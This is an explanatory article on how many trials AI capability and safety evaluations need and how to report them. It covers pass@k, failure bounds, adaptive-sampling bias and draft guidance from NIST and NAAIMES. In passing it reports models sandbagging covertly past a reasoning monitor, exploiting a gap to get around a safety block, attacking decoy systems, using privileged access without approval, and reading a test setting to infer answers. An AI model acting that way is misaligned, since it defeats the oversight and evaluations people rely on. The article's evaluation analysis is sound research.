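Random guessing is less likely to produce a pass when there are more possible answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a virology test in which each question has four to ten statements and the model must select exactly the true ones. Four statements allow 16 possible selections, so random guessing passes at least one of three trials 18% of the time. The chance is 0.3% for ten statements, which allow 1,024 selections, and also for an AIME problem, which has 1,000 possible answers.

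Even when guessing is very unlikely to work, a model may pass in an unintended way. In one test, OpenAI gave models five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide the fact that only one candidate was correct, but some interim versions inferred it from a setting on the test computer whose name included "single_true". In another test, Astra had to attack a browser component through a particular known flaw. It failed, then succeeded with a different flaw it recalled. This showed that Astra could attack the component, but not that it could exploit the assigned flaw.

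Checking passes becomes more important as the number of trials grows, because each failed attempt is another chance for the grader to pass it by mistake. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts. A model that cannot do the task then has a 6% chance of getting at least one pass in three trials, and a 78% chance in 75 trials. An evaluator who relies on a single success should therefore read the record of that attempt.

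### Why failures are weaker evidence

A model with a pass probability of 0.2 fails all three trials 51% of the time. An evaluator who concludes from 0 of 3 that a model cannot do a task will be wrong about half the time for such models, although a user who tried ten times would probably succeed. These are the chances of seeing only failures:

| Pass probability p | 3 trials | 10 trials | 75 trials |
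|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 90% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 60% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A 2025 test shows how much ten trials can establish. Google had announced that an experimental version of its Deep Think model achieved a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The public version scored 61% on the same problems, compared with 83% for the experimental version. To compensate for this gap, Epoch AI gave the public version ten attempts at each of two problems from the 2024 Olympiad, which it rated 8 and 9 out of 10 for difficulty. The model failed all 20 attempts.

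For each problem, ten failures give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 26% for p, because a model with that pass probability would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Together, the 20 failures limit the average of the two pass probabilities to 14%. The model could still have had a 20% chance of solving one of the two problems on any given attempt at it.

These limits apply only to the public Deep Think model of 2025. The experimental version had already solved both 2025 Olympiad problems that Epoch AI rated 8 for difficulty, so the public version's failures did not show that such problems were too hard for AI in general.

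Failures can also make one model look less able than another when the difference may be luck. GPT-5 failed one of the 15 harder HMMT problems that Epoch AI examined in all four attempts, while other models, including the smaller GPT-5-mini, solved it at least once. Four failures are consistent with a pass probability as high as 53%, so they give little reason to think GPT-5 couldn't solve the problem.

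More trials reduce the role of luck, but they don't show what the model could do with a better prompt, better tools or a larger budget. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on a model's capabilities for this reason. In one OpenAI test, Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. It first succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. With a 24-hour limit, the attempt would have failed, and repeating it under the same limit might only have produced more failures.

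A model can also fail because it refuses to answer. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge related to biological threats, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra's true level of knowledge probably lies between the two scores, since it might have answered some of those questions wrongly. Repeating the questions would not narrow this range if the model refuses the same ones every time. For some tests, OpenAI therefore uses a version of the model that has not learned to refuse.

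Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to rule out. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on 400 questions about hazardous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the sandbagging. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can hide sandbagging when told to, but it doesn't show that Astra does so on its own. Google DeepMind found no sandbagging when it checked records of Gemini 3 Pro's tests.

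An evaluator can strengthen a claim of inability by trying several prompts, adding tools and raising the time limit, but the claim still covers only the set-ups tested. By contrast, a model's genuine success in one set-up still counts even if it fails in others.

### What developers count as "solved"

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer systems, before releasing them. In its November 2025 report, Google DeepMind says that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with 6 of 12 for the Gemini 2.5 models. To prove it had solved a challenge, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. A challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, and an appendix gives the number of attempts for Gemini 3 Pro as 75.

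In the terms used for other benchmarks, "11 of 12" is therefore a pass@75 score. It is consistent with any mean pass rate from 1.2%, with one success on each of the 11 challenges, to 91.7%, with 75 successes on each. A challenge that the model passes 3% of the time would have a 90% chance of counting as solved with 75 attempts, but only a 9% chance with three.

Such a generous rule makes sense for this purpose because an attacker can often try many times and needs only one success. A developer who reported the average pass rate could therefore underestimate the danger. The rule would be a poor guide for a company that wanted to test its own security with the model every night, because the company would need to know how often a single attempt works.

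Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200, so Gemini 3 Pro did not score higher than them simply because it had more attempts. However, its attempts were longer and it had extra tools, including web search. Google DeepMind acknowledges that these changes prevent a strict comparison.

On two of the 11 solved challenges, Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut. Experts studied the attempts and decided that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them as intended. To be cautious, Google DeepMind counted both as solved. Counting them as unsolved would have reduced the score to 9 of 12.

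Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 newer challenges, which require several stages of an attack in a row. Google DeepMind used this preliminary result as evidence that the model remained below its critical level for cybersecurity, although the 11 challenges it did solve had triggered an early warning. If the newer challenges also had 75 attempts each, which the report does not specify, the upper limit for p on each would be about 4%. That would be much stronger evidence than three failures, but it would apply only to the tools and limits in the test.

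Google DeepMind's tests of AI research skills also count the best of several attempts. On most tasks, the model gets 16 attempts of two hours each. On one task, Google DeepMind averages the scores instead, because the model cannot see them and so would have no way of knowing which attempt to submit.

OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra uses several scoring rules. For SRE-Bench, a set of 262 tasks in analysing programs without their source code, it reports both pass@1 and pass@4. Astra's pass@4 was 99.2% (260 tasks), compared with 68.7% (180 tasks) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reporting both lets readers distinguish what the model can do in four tries from what it usually does in one.

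ExploitBench tests attacks on 41 known flaws in a browser component. Each flaw has 16 checkpoints, and OpenAI counts a checkpoint if any of five attempts reaches it. A model could therefore receive credit for ten checkpoints without reaching more than six in any single attempt. A flaw receives full credit if any attempt runs the model's own code on the target. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that it may have learned about some of the flaws in training.

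An outside evaluation of Astra shows the difference between occasional and typical success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 simulated attack scenarios, but that its average success rate was 59%. The model never succeeded in the tenth scenario, so its average for the other nine was about 66%. Irregular does not give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how strongly the failures in the tenth scenario suggest inability.

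Several model calls can also form one attempt by a larger system. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a security agent that calls a small model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, up to five times and combines the results into a single report. A test of this agent shows what the calls can achieve together, but not how often a single call would succeed.

When developers test whether a model resists attacks, the strict rule requires every trial to pass. In OpenAI's tests with persistent attackers, the model succeeds only if it withholds unsafe help in every attempt. The security company Gray Swan separately tested whether instructions hidden in websites and files could redirect the model. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, Astra's 8.5% would correspond to a 0.6% chance per attempt,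 and three attempts would reveal the weakness less than 2% of the time.

### Rare failures and clean records

Finding rare failures takes many trials, but adding trials also changes some summary statistics automatically. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (February 2026), Broadwater compared results from 3 and 100 responses per prompt. The study used about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and privacy violations. It tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) at temperature 0.

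Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the responses. A response counted as a failure if it was harmful or incoherent, or if it did not explicitly refuse a harmful request. With three responses per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 responses per prompt, every model had fewer prompts without a failure, and failures appeared in many more risk categories. Broadwater concludes that tests with few responses can substantially understate the risk of using a model repeatedly.

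The first two changes would be expected even if the model behaved identically in both tests, because every extra response is another chance to fail. Suppose every prompt has a failure probability of 1%:

| Expected result | 3 responses per prompt | 100 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no observed failure | 97% | 37% |
| Risk categories with at least one failure | 14% | 99% |
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |

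A chart of clean prompts or affected categories would make safety appear to drop sharply, although the model fails equally often in both tests. The drop is informative only if readers can infer something about the failure rates from its size.

Average failure rates avoid this problem because their expected value doesn't depend on the number of responses. With 100 responses per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. The choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the gap. That choice would matter most if each model always passed some prompts and always failed the rest, and even then the gap would be about 2.3 standard errors, assuming the two models' failures were unrelated.

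How much safer GPT-OSS looks depends on what counts as a failure:

| Responses counted as failures | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful or not an explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful, not an explicit refusal or incoherent | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were responses without an explicit refusal, a category that under the judge's instructions included even safe, ethical answers to harmful requests. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent answers. GPT-OSS had the lower failure rate under every definition, but for harmful responses alone the same cautious calculation gives a gap of only about 1.5 standard errors. The evidence that it would produce less harmful content on other prompts is therefore weaker.

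Broadwater's claim that three responses made the two models look alike is harder to accept. With three responses, Gemma averaged 0.978 and GPT-OSS averaged 0.989. The scoring rule gives 1 point for a safe response, 0.5 for a response without an explicit refusal, and 0 for other failures. Applying this rule to the results from 100 responses gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Three responses should have produced about the same averages, with somewhat more random variation.

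For 270 independent responses, that variation would have a standard deviation of less than 0.02, so chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 0.10 and 0.06. The tests probably differed in something besides the number of responses, perhaps the judging. The scoring rule also makes the models look more similar than their failure rates do, because each of Gemma's many responses without an explicit refusal earns half a point.

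Broadwater compared temperatures using equal numbers of responses, so the number of responses does not affect those results either. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models changed little. Testing GPT-OSS only at temperature 0 would have made it look less safe than it was at the higher setting.

Broadwater converts Gemma's failure rate into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 requests. That figure applies to requests like the 90 prompts, which come from a benchmark of safety risks. A public chatbot receives many ordinary requests, so its overall failure rate could be very different.

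Sampling 100 responses helps most with individual prompts. If a prompt has a 1% failure probability, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 3% with three responses and 63% with 100. Even 100 may be too few for serious but rare behaviour. In one of OpenAI's tests, a safety system blocked GPT-5.6 Sol's requested action, and in 0.3% of attempts the model exploited a gap in the system to get around the block. An evaluator would need about 1,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

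### Reliability apart from average accuracy

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026), a response to proposed US guidance on benchmark testing, argues that evaluators should measure reliability separately from accuracy. It draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which the researchers ran each task five times and used twelve measures of reliability.

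Their central example involves two models with the same average score. One always fails the same tasks, and the other fails different tasks each time. Suppose both average 70% on 100 items. These are the expected pass counts from three trials if the second model has a pass probability of 0.7 on every item:

| Model | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 30 items | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
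| May fail any item | 3 | 19 | 44 | 34 |

The first model's developer could work on the 30 items the model fails, but the second model has no specific set of weak items to fix. Three trials per item are plenty to tell these two models apart across a whole benchmark.

The Princeton researchers divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether the model behaves the same way when the conditions stay the same. Robustness is whether it still works when the wording of a request changes or a tool fails. Predictability is whether the model can identify when it is likely to be wrong. Safety is how much harm its failures cause. Three identical trials measure only part of consistency, because a model can reach the same result by very different steps.

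The researchers found that accuracy rose steadily across models released from early 2024 to late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. They describe the findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. The study predates models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show whether the pattern has continued.

Consistency is not strictly independent of raw capability, although the researchers describe all four parts of reliability that way. A model that passes 99% of trials has little room to be inconsistent, while one that passes half of them may be completely consistent or completely unpredictable. A model that fails every trial is also perfectly consistent, even though it is useless. Consistency is therefore most informative beside the average score, particularly for comparing models with similar averages.

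Errors in a benchmark can make a model look unreliable. If the answer key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer will look overconfident. Removing items with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, improved predictability scores for almost every model.

Researchers at Princeton University suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system whose output a person reviews, but not for one that acts alone. At 1,000 requests a day, a system with 90% accuracy would fail about 100 times a day. That count would not show whether the failures were badly formatted messages or incorrect refunds, so the researchers also want reports on how severe the failures are.

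A benchmark with many items can support a strong claim about average reliability even with only three trials per item. If a model passes all 300 trials on a 100-item benchmark, the one-sided 95% lower limit for its average pass probability on those items is 99%. But the same results are compatible with a pass probability as low as 37% on one item, as long as the model nearly always passes the others. A user whose work depends on that item could see the model fail 63% of the time.

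A perfect record is also weak evidence of how a model will behave outside the test. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a decoy system in 55.4% of attempts at especially difficult security tasks, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this does not show Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, because the test involved only two decoy services. In a broader simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

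## Choosing the number of trials and reporting the result

Three trials per item are more than an evaluator needs for some purposes and far too few for others. The table gives suitable counts for common purposes, assuming independent trials under fixed settings:

| Purpose | Trials of each item | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the average on similar items | 1, or 2 to 3 if new items are expensive | New items narrow the interval more than repeats do |
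| Estimate the average on these exact items | 3, and at least 2 | One trial cannot reveal inconsistency |
| Measure how much results vary between trials | 3 to 5 | The estimate depends on how many items have mixed results |
| Compare two versions of a model on the same items | 3 or more | Shared difficulty cancels out, but randomness in the answers does not |
| Report pass@k or pass^k | At least k | No unbiased estimate exists with fewer |
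| Show that a model passes one item more than 90% of the time | 29, all passes | A model at exactly 90% would do this less than 5% of the time |
| Show that a failure rate is below 1% | 299, no failures | A model that fails 1% of the time would do this less than 5% of the time |

The 299 trials in the last row need not all use the same item. If the claim concerns a type of request, such as refund requests, testing 299 different requests drawn at random is better than testing one request 299 times.

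Estimates of trial-to-trial variation are rough even with many items. If 20 of 100 items have mixed results after three trials, the estimated within-item variance is 0.067, with a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.09.

An evaluator with several purposes can run different numbers of trials on different items. Suppose a decision depends on two items in a 40-item benchmark, and the evaluator wants to show that each has a pass probability above 95%. Running 59 trials on each of those two and three on each of the rest takes 232 trials, compared with 2,360 for running 59 on every item. This introduces no bias as long as the evaluator picks the two items before seeing any results.

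### Adaptive sampling

Evaluators often can't tell in advance how variable a model will be. Adaptive sampling starts with a few trials and adds more until the estimate is precise enough. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes this procedure for testing language models on software work:

1. Choose a minimum number of trials, a maximum width for the 95% confidence interval and a budget in tokens.
2. Run the minimum number of trials and calculate the interval.
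3. If the interval is too wide and some of the budget remains, run one more trial and recalculate.
4. Stop when the interval is narrow enough or the budget is used up.

For pass-or-fail results, Ortin uses the Wilson interval, which is still 56 percentage points wide after three passes in three trials. The normal interval would have zero width, so the procedure would stop as soon as it reached the minimum number of trials. Narrowing the Wilson interval to 10 points takes 35 trials if they all pass and 381 if half of them do, so most of the budget goes to items with inconsistent results.

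Ortin demonstrates the method on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, adding whole runs instead of single trials. The minimum was 30 runs and the maximum width was one percentage point. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite met the target at the minimum, with a mean score of 93.4%. A small Qwen programming model had a mean score of 82.4%, but its scores varied more between runs and it needed 67 runs to meet the target. Because its answers were shorter, those 67 runs used only 4% more tokens than Gemini's 30.

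The one-point target applies to benchmark accuracy on those 164 problems. Ortin's published figures imply a 95% interval of about ±3 points for Gemini's generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on similar problems, and extra runs could not reduce that to ±0.5. An evaluator who applied the same stopping rule to generalized accuracy would never meet the target and would run trials until the budget ran out.

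The ranking of the two models doesn't depend on this choice. Ortin's interval for Gemini's lead on the 164 problems is 10.3 to 11.6 points. For similar problems, a rough calculation without pairing gives 6 to 16 points, which is wider but still well above zero.

### The bias from extending only mixed items

Adaptive sampling can mislead when early luck decides which items get more trials. Suppose an evaluator runs three trials of each item, accepts 3 of 3 and 0 of 3 as final, and continues every mixed item to ten trials. For items with a pass probability of 0.8, this takes 6.4 trials on average instead of ten, but it also inflates the score:

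| First three trials | Chance | Next step | Average reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 passes | 51.2% | Stop | 100% |
| 2 passes | 38.4% | Seven more trials | 76% |
| 1 pass | 9.6% | Seven more trials | 66% |
| 0 passes | 0.8% | Stop | 0% |

The reported rates average 87% when weighted by their probabilities. If the model passes the first three trials by luck, the item keeps its perfect score, but if it fails one of them by bad luck, seven more trials reduce the effect of that failure on the reported rate.

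When mixed items continue to n trials in total, the bias is

(1 − 3/n) · p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The bias is zero at p = 0.5 and negative below it, so an item with a pass probability of 0.2 has an average reported rate of 13%. The rule would therefore widen a true 60-point gap between a strong and a weak model to 73 points. Adding trials to the mixed items makes the bias worse. At p = 0.8, it grows from 6.7 points with ten trials toward 9.6 points as n increases.

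The effect on a benchmark average can be much smaller. With the beta distribution fitted to GPT-6 Astra's website results, the rule would raise the average by about 0.1 points, because few items have middling pass probabilities and the upward and downward errors nearly cancel. Individual scores would still be misleading, because every 100% in the final table would be based on only three trials. An item with an early failure cannot return to 100%.

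A rule that stops testing once the Wilson interval is narrow enough has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the target width is 20 percentage points, the minimum is ten trials and the model's pass probability on the item is 0.95. The evaluator stops after 16 straight passes, which happens 44% of the time, but needs at least 24 trials if any of those 16 fails. The reported rate therefore averages about 96% instead of 95%. Ortin advises evaluators to report the stopping rule and assess it together with the interval's coverage, but does not calculate this bias.

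The simplest remedy is to give every item the same number of extra trials, as in the HumanEval test. This requires ten trials per item, instead of an average of 6.4 when the pass probability is 0.8.

If that costs too much, the evaluator can treat the first three trials as a screening stage and discard them when reporting on the extended items. The seven new trials of those items average 80%, which is the true rate. The evaluator must not combine these new rates with the 100% scores of items that stopped early, because the overall average would then be 90%, even further from the true rate. For the benchmark average, the first three trials of every item give an unbiased estimate.

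The third remedy is to fit a model, such as the beta-binomial, to all the results. An item with pass probability p and c passes in n trials contributes pᶜ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ to the likelihood, whether the evaluator fixed n in advance or chose it from the earlier results. The model therefore accounts for the stopping rule if it includes every trial of every item. If all pass probabilities are equally common across items, it estimates 80% for an item that stopped at 3 of 3, instead of the raw 100%. The correction depends on the assumed distribution of pass probabilities, and it fails if the evaluator ran more trials on some items for reasons that the data don't record.

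Dividing all passes by all trials doesn't solve the problem, because items with mixed results have more trials and so count for more. If a model always passes half the items and has a 50% chance of passing each trial on the rest, its true average pass rate is 75%, but the pooled rate would be about 63%.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

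NIST's draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, it advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims beyond what the benchmark covers. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It also names two sources of variation, the randomness of the model's answers and the choice of items, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item beside the totals.

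The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated trials a basic requirement, arguing that a single run should never serve as evidence of reliable ability. They are right about claims of reliability, but requiring repeated trials for every evaluation would waste money when an evaluator wants only an average score on similar items and can get new items cheaply.

The second document comes from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, including the United States and the United Kingdom. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July as the network's first guidance of this kind. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (the network's abbreviation is NAAIMES) is more specific than the NIST announcement. It asks evaluators to:

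- run several trials per item, balance the number against the budget and record the choice
- state how they combined the trials, because pass@k, a majority vote and a mean measure different things
- report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals
- keep full logs, with the model version, provider, code version and settings.

NAAIMES does not recommend a specific number of trials. It also does not say what evaluators with little money should prioritise, which is often the hardest part of the decision.

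NAAIMES advises evaluators to refine prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for refinement and 20–30% for the final score, although it says the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage. With a 40-item benchmark, this split would leave only 8 to 12 items for the final score, and extra trials could not make up for the missing items.

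The NAAIMES document gives no guidance on colours or score bands and excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. NIST's announcement, Smith's summary and the Princeton comment do not mention bands either. NAAIMES does describe preregistration as good practice, which means agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the report before testing the model. A draft that includes the coloured grid would have to specify where each band begins.

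### A coloured row rewritten in full

The ten-item example can show what a fuller report looks like. With red, amber and green, its row would contain only the colours in the second line of this table. The third line replaces them with pass counts:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare row | green | green | green | green | amber | amber | amber | red | red | red |
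| Rewritten row | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |

In the finished chart, each count would sit in a shaded cell, with these notes underneath (the model, dates and settings are invented):

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trials | Three per item, on November 2, 3 and 4, 2026; number fixed in advance; none missing or repeated |
| Model and settings | Model X, version of October 14, from its developer's service; default temperature; high reasoning effort; no web access |
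| Test conditions | Two-hour limit; four processors and 16 GB of memory; version 1.2 of the prompts and automated tests |
| Shades | One per count, from light for 0 to dark for 3; fixed on October 30 |
| Summary | Mean pass rate of 53% (16 of 30 trials) |
| 95% interval | 21% to 86%, for the mean pass rate on similar items (t distribution) |
| Records | A file with the date, result and full transcript of each trial |

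A reader who saw only the row of colours, and knew there were three trials per item, could tell only that the mean pass rate was between 50% and 60%. Without the number of trials, the range would be wider. For example, if each item had ten trials and amber meant 1 to 9 passes, the same colours would fit any mean from 43% to 67%.

The notes identify what the interval estimates because the same results give a narrower range, roughly 42% to 65%, for benchmark accuracy. Even that narrower range is approximate, because it relies on only three mixed items. The range of 21% to 86% assumes that the ten items resemble a random sample of similar tasks. If the evaluator picked them for being unusually hard, this wider range is of little use for estimating performance on ordinary work.

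Processors and memory belong in the notes because, in Anthropic's experiments on Terminal-Bench, they shifted the score by more than the few points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard. The SafeLLM4SE reporting standard does not name processors or memory, but it lists other useful details, including the exact prompts, the time of the test, the number of tokens and any rule for stopping early. It also calls for a measure of variation between repeated trials or runs, which the printed counts in this report provide by showing which items had mixed results.

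Transcripts let other people check whether passes were genuine and find out why trials failed. The Princeton researchers examined transcripts from τ-bench and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, which the final scores could not have shown. Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, point out that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder to scrutinise.

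However, if every transcript is published, the questions and often the answers may end up in the training data of later models. NAAIMES notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. One compromise is to publish the result of every trial under an item number, release transcripts for a few retired items, and let outside reviewers read the rest in confidence. The trial results alone would let others recalculate the summary and compare models item by item.

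### Cost and the wish for a simple picture

Most of these improvements take little work. An evaluator who has already run the trials has the counts, and the software can save the settings automatically. A grid of 20 models and 40 items can share one set of notes if the conditions were the same for every model, with a short entry for any exception. Extra trials require the most resources. That grid takes 2,400 trials at three per cell, 8,000 at ten and 47,200 at 59, so an evaluator should use the larger counts only for the few items that matter most.

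Hiding the interval would not make the result more precise, and printed counts hardly complicate the picture. A stronger objection to this detail is that busy readers want a simple picture and may ignore a page of notes. Colour helps them find patterns, and an interval of 21% to 86% can make an evaluation look like a failure. These readers can look at the shades and one sentence: "The model passed about half of its trials, but ten items are too few to predict its success rate on similar work."

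Some readers need a yes or no answer, and an evaluator can provide one by agreeing on a rule before the test. A company might let a model do a task unsupervised only if it passes 59 out of 59 trials, or at least 92 out of 93. Meeting either rule supports a pass probability above 95%, but a model with a pass probability of 99% would meet the first rule 55% of the time and the second 76%.
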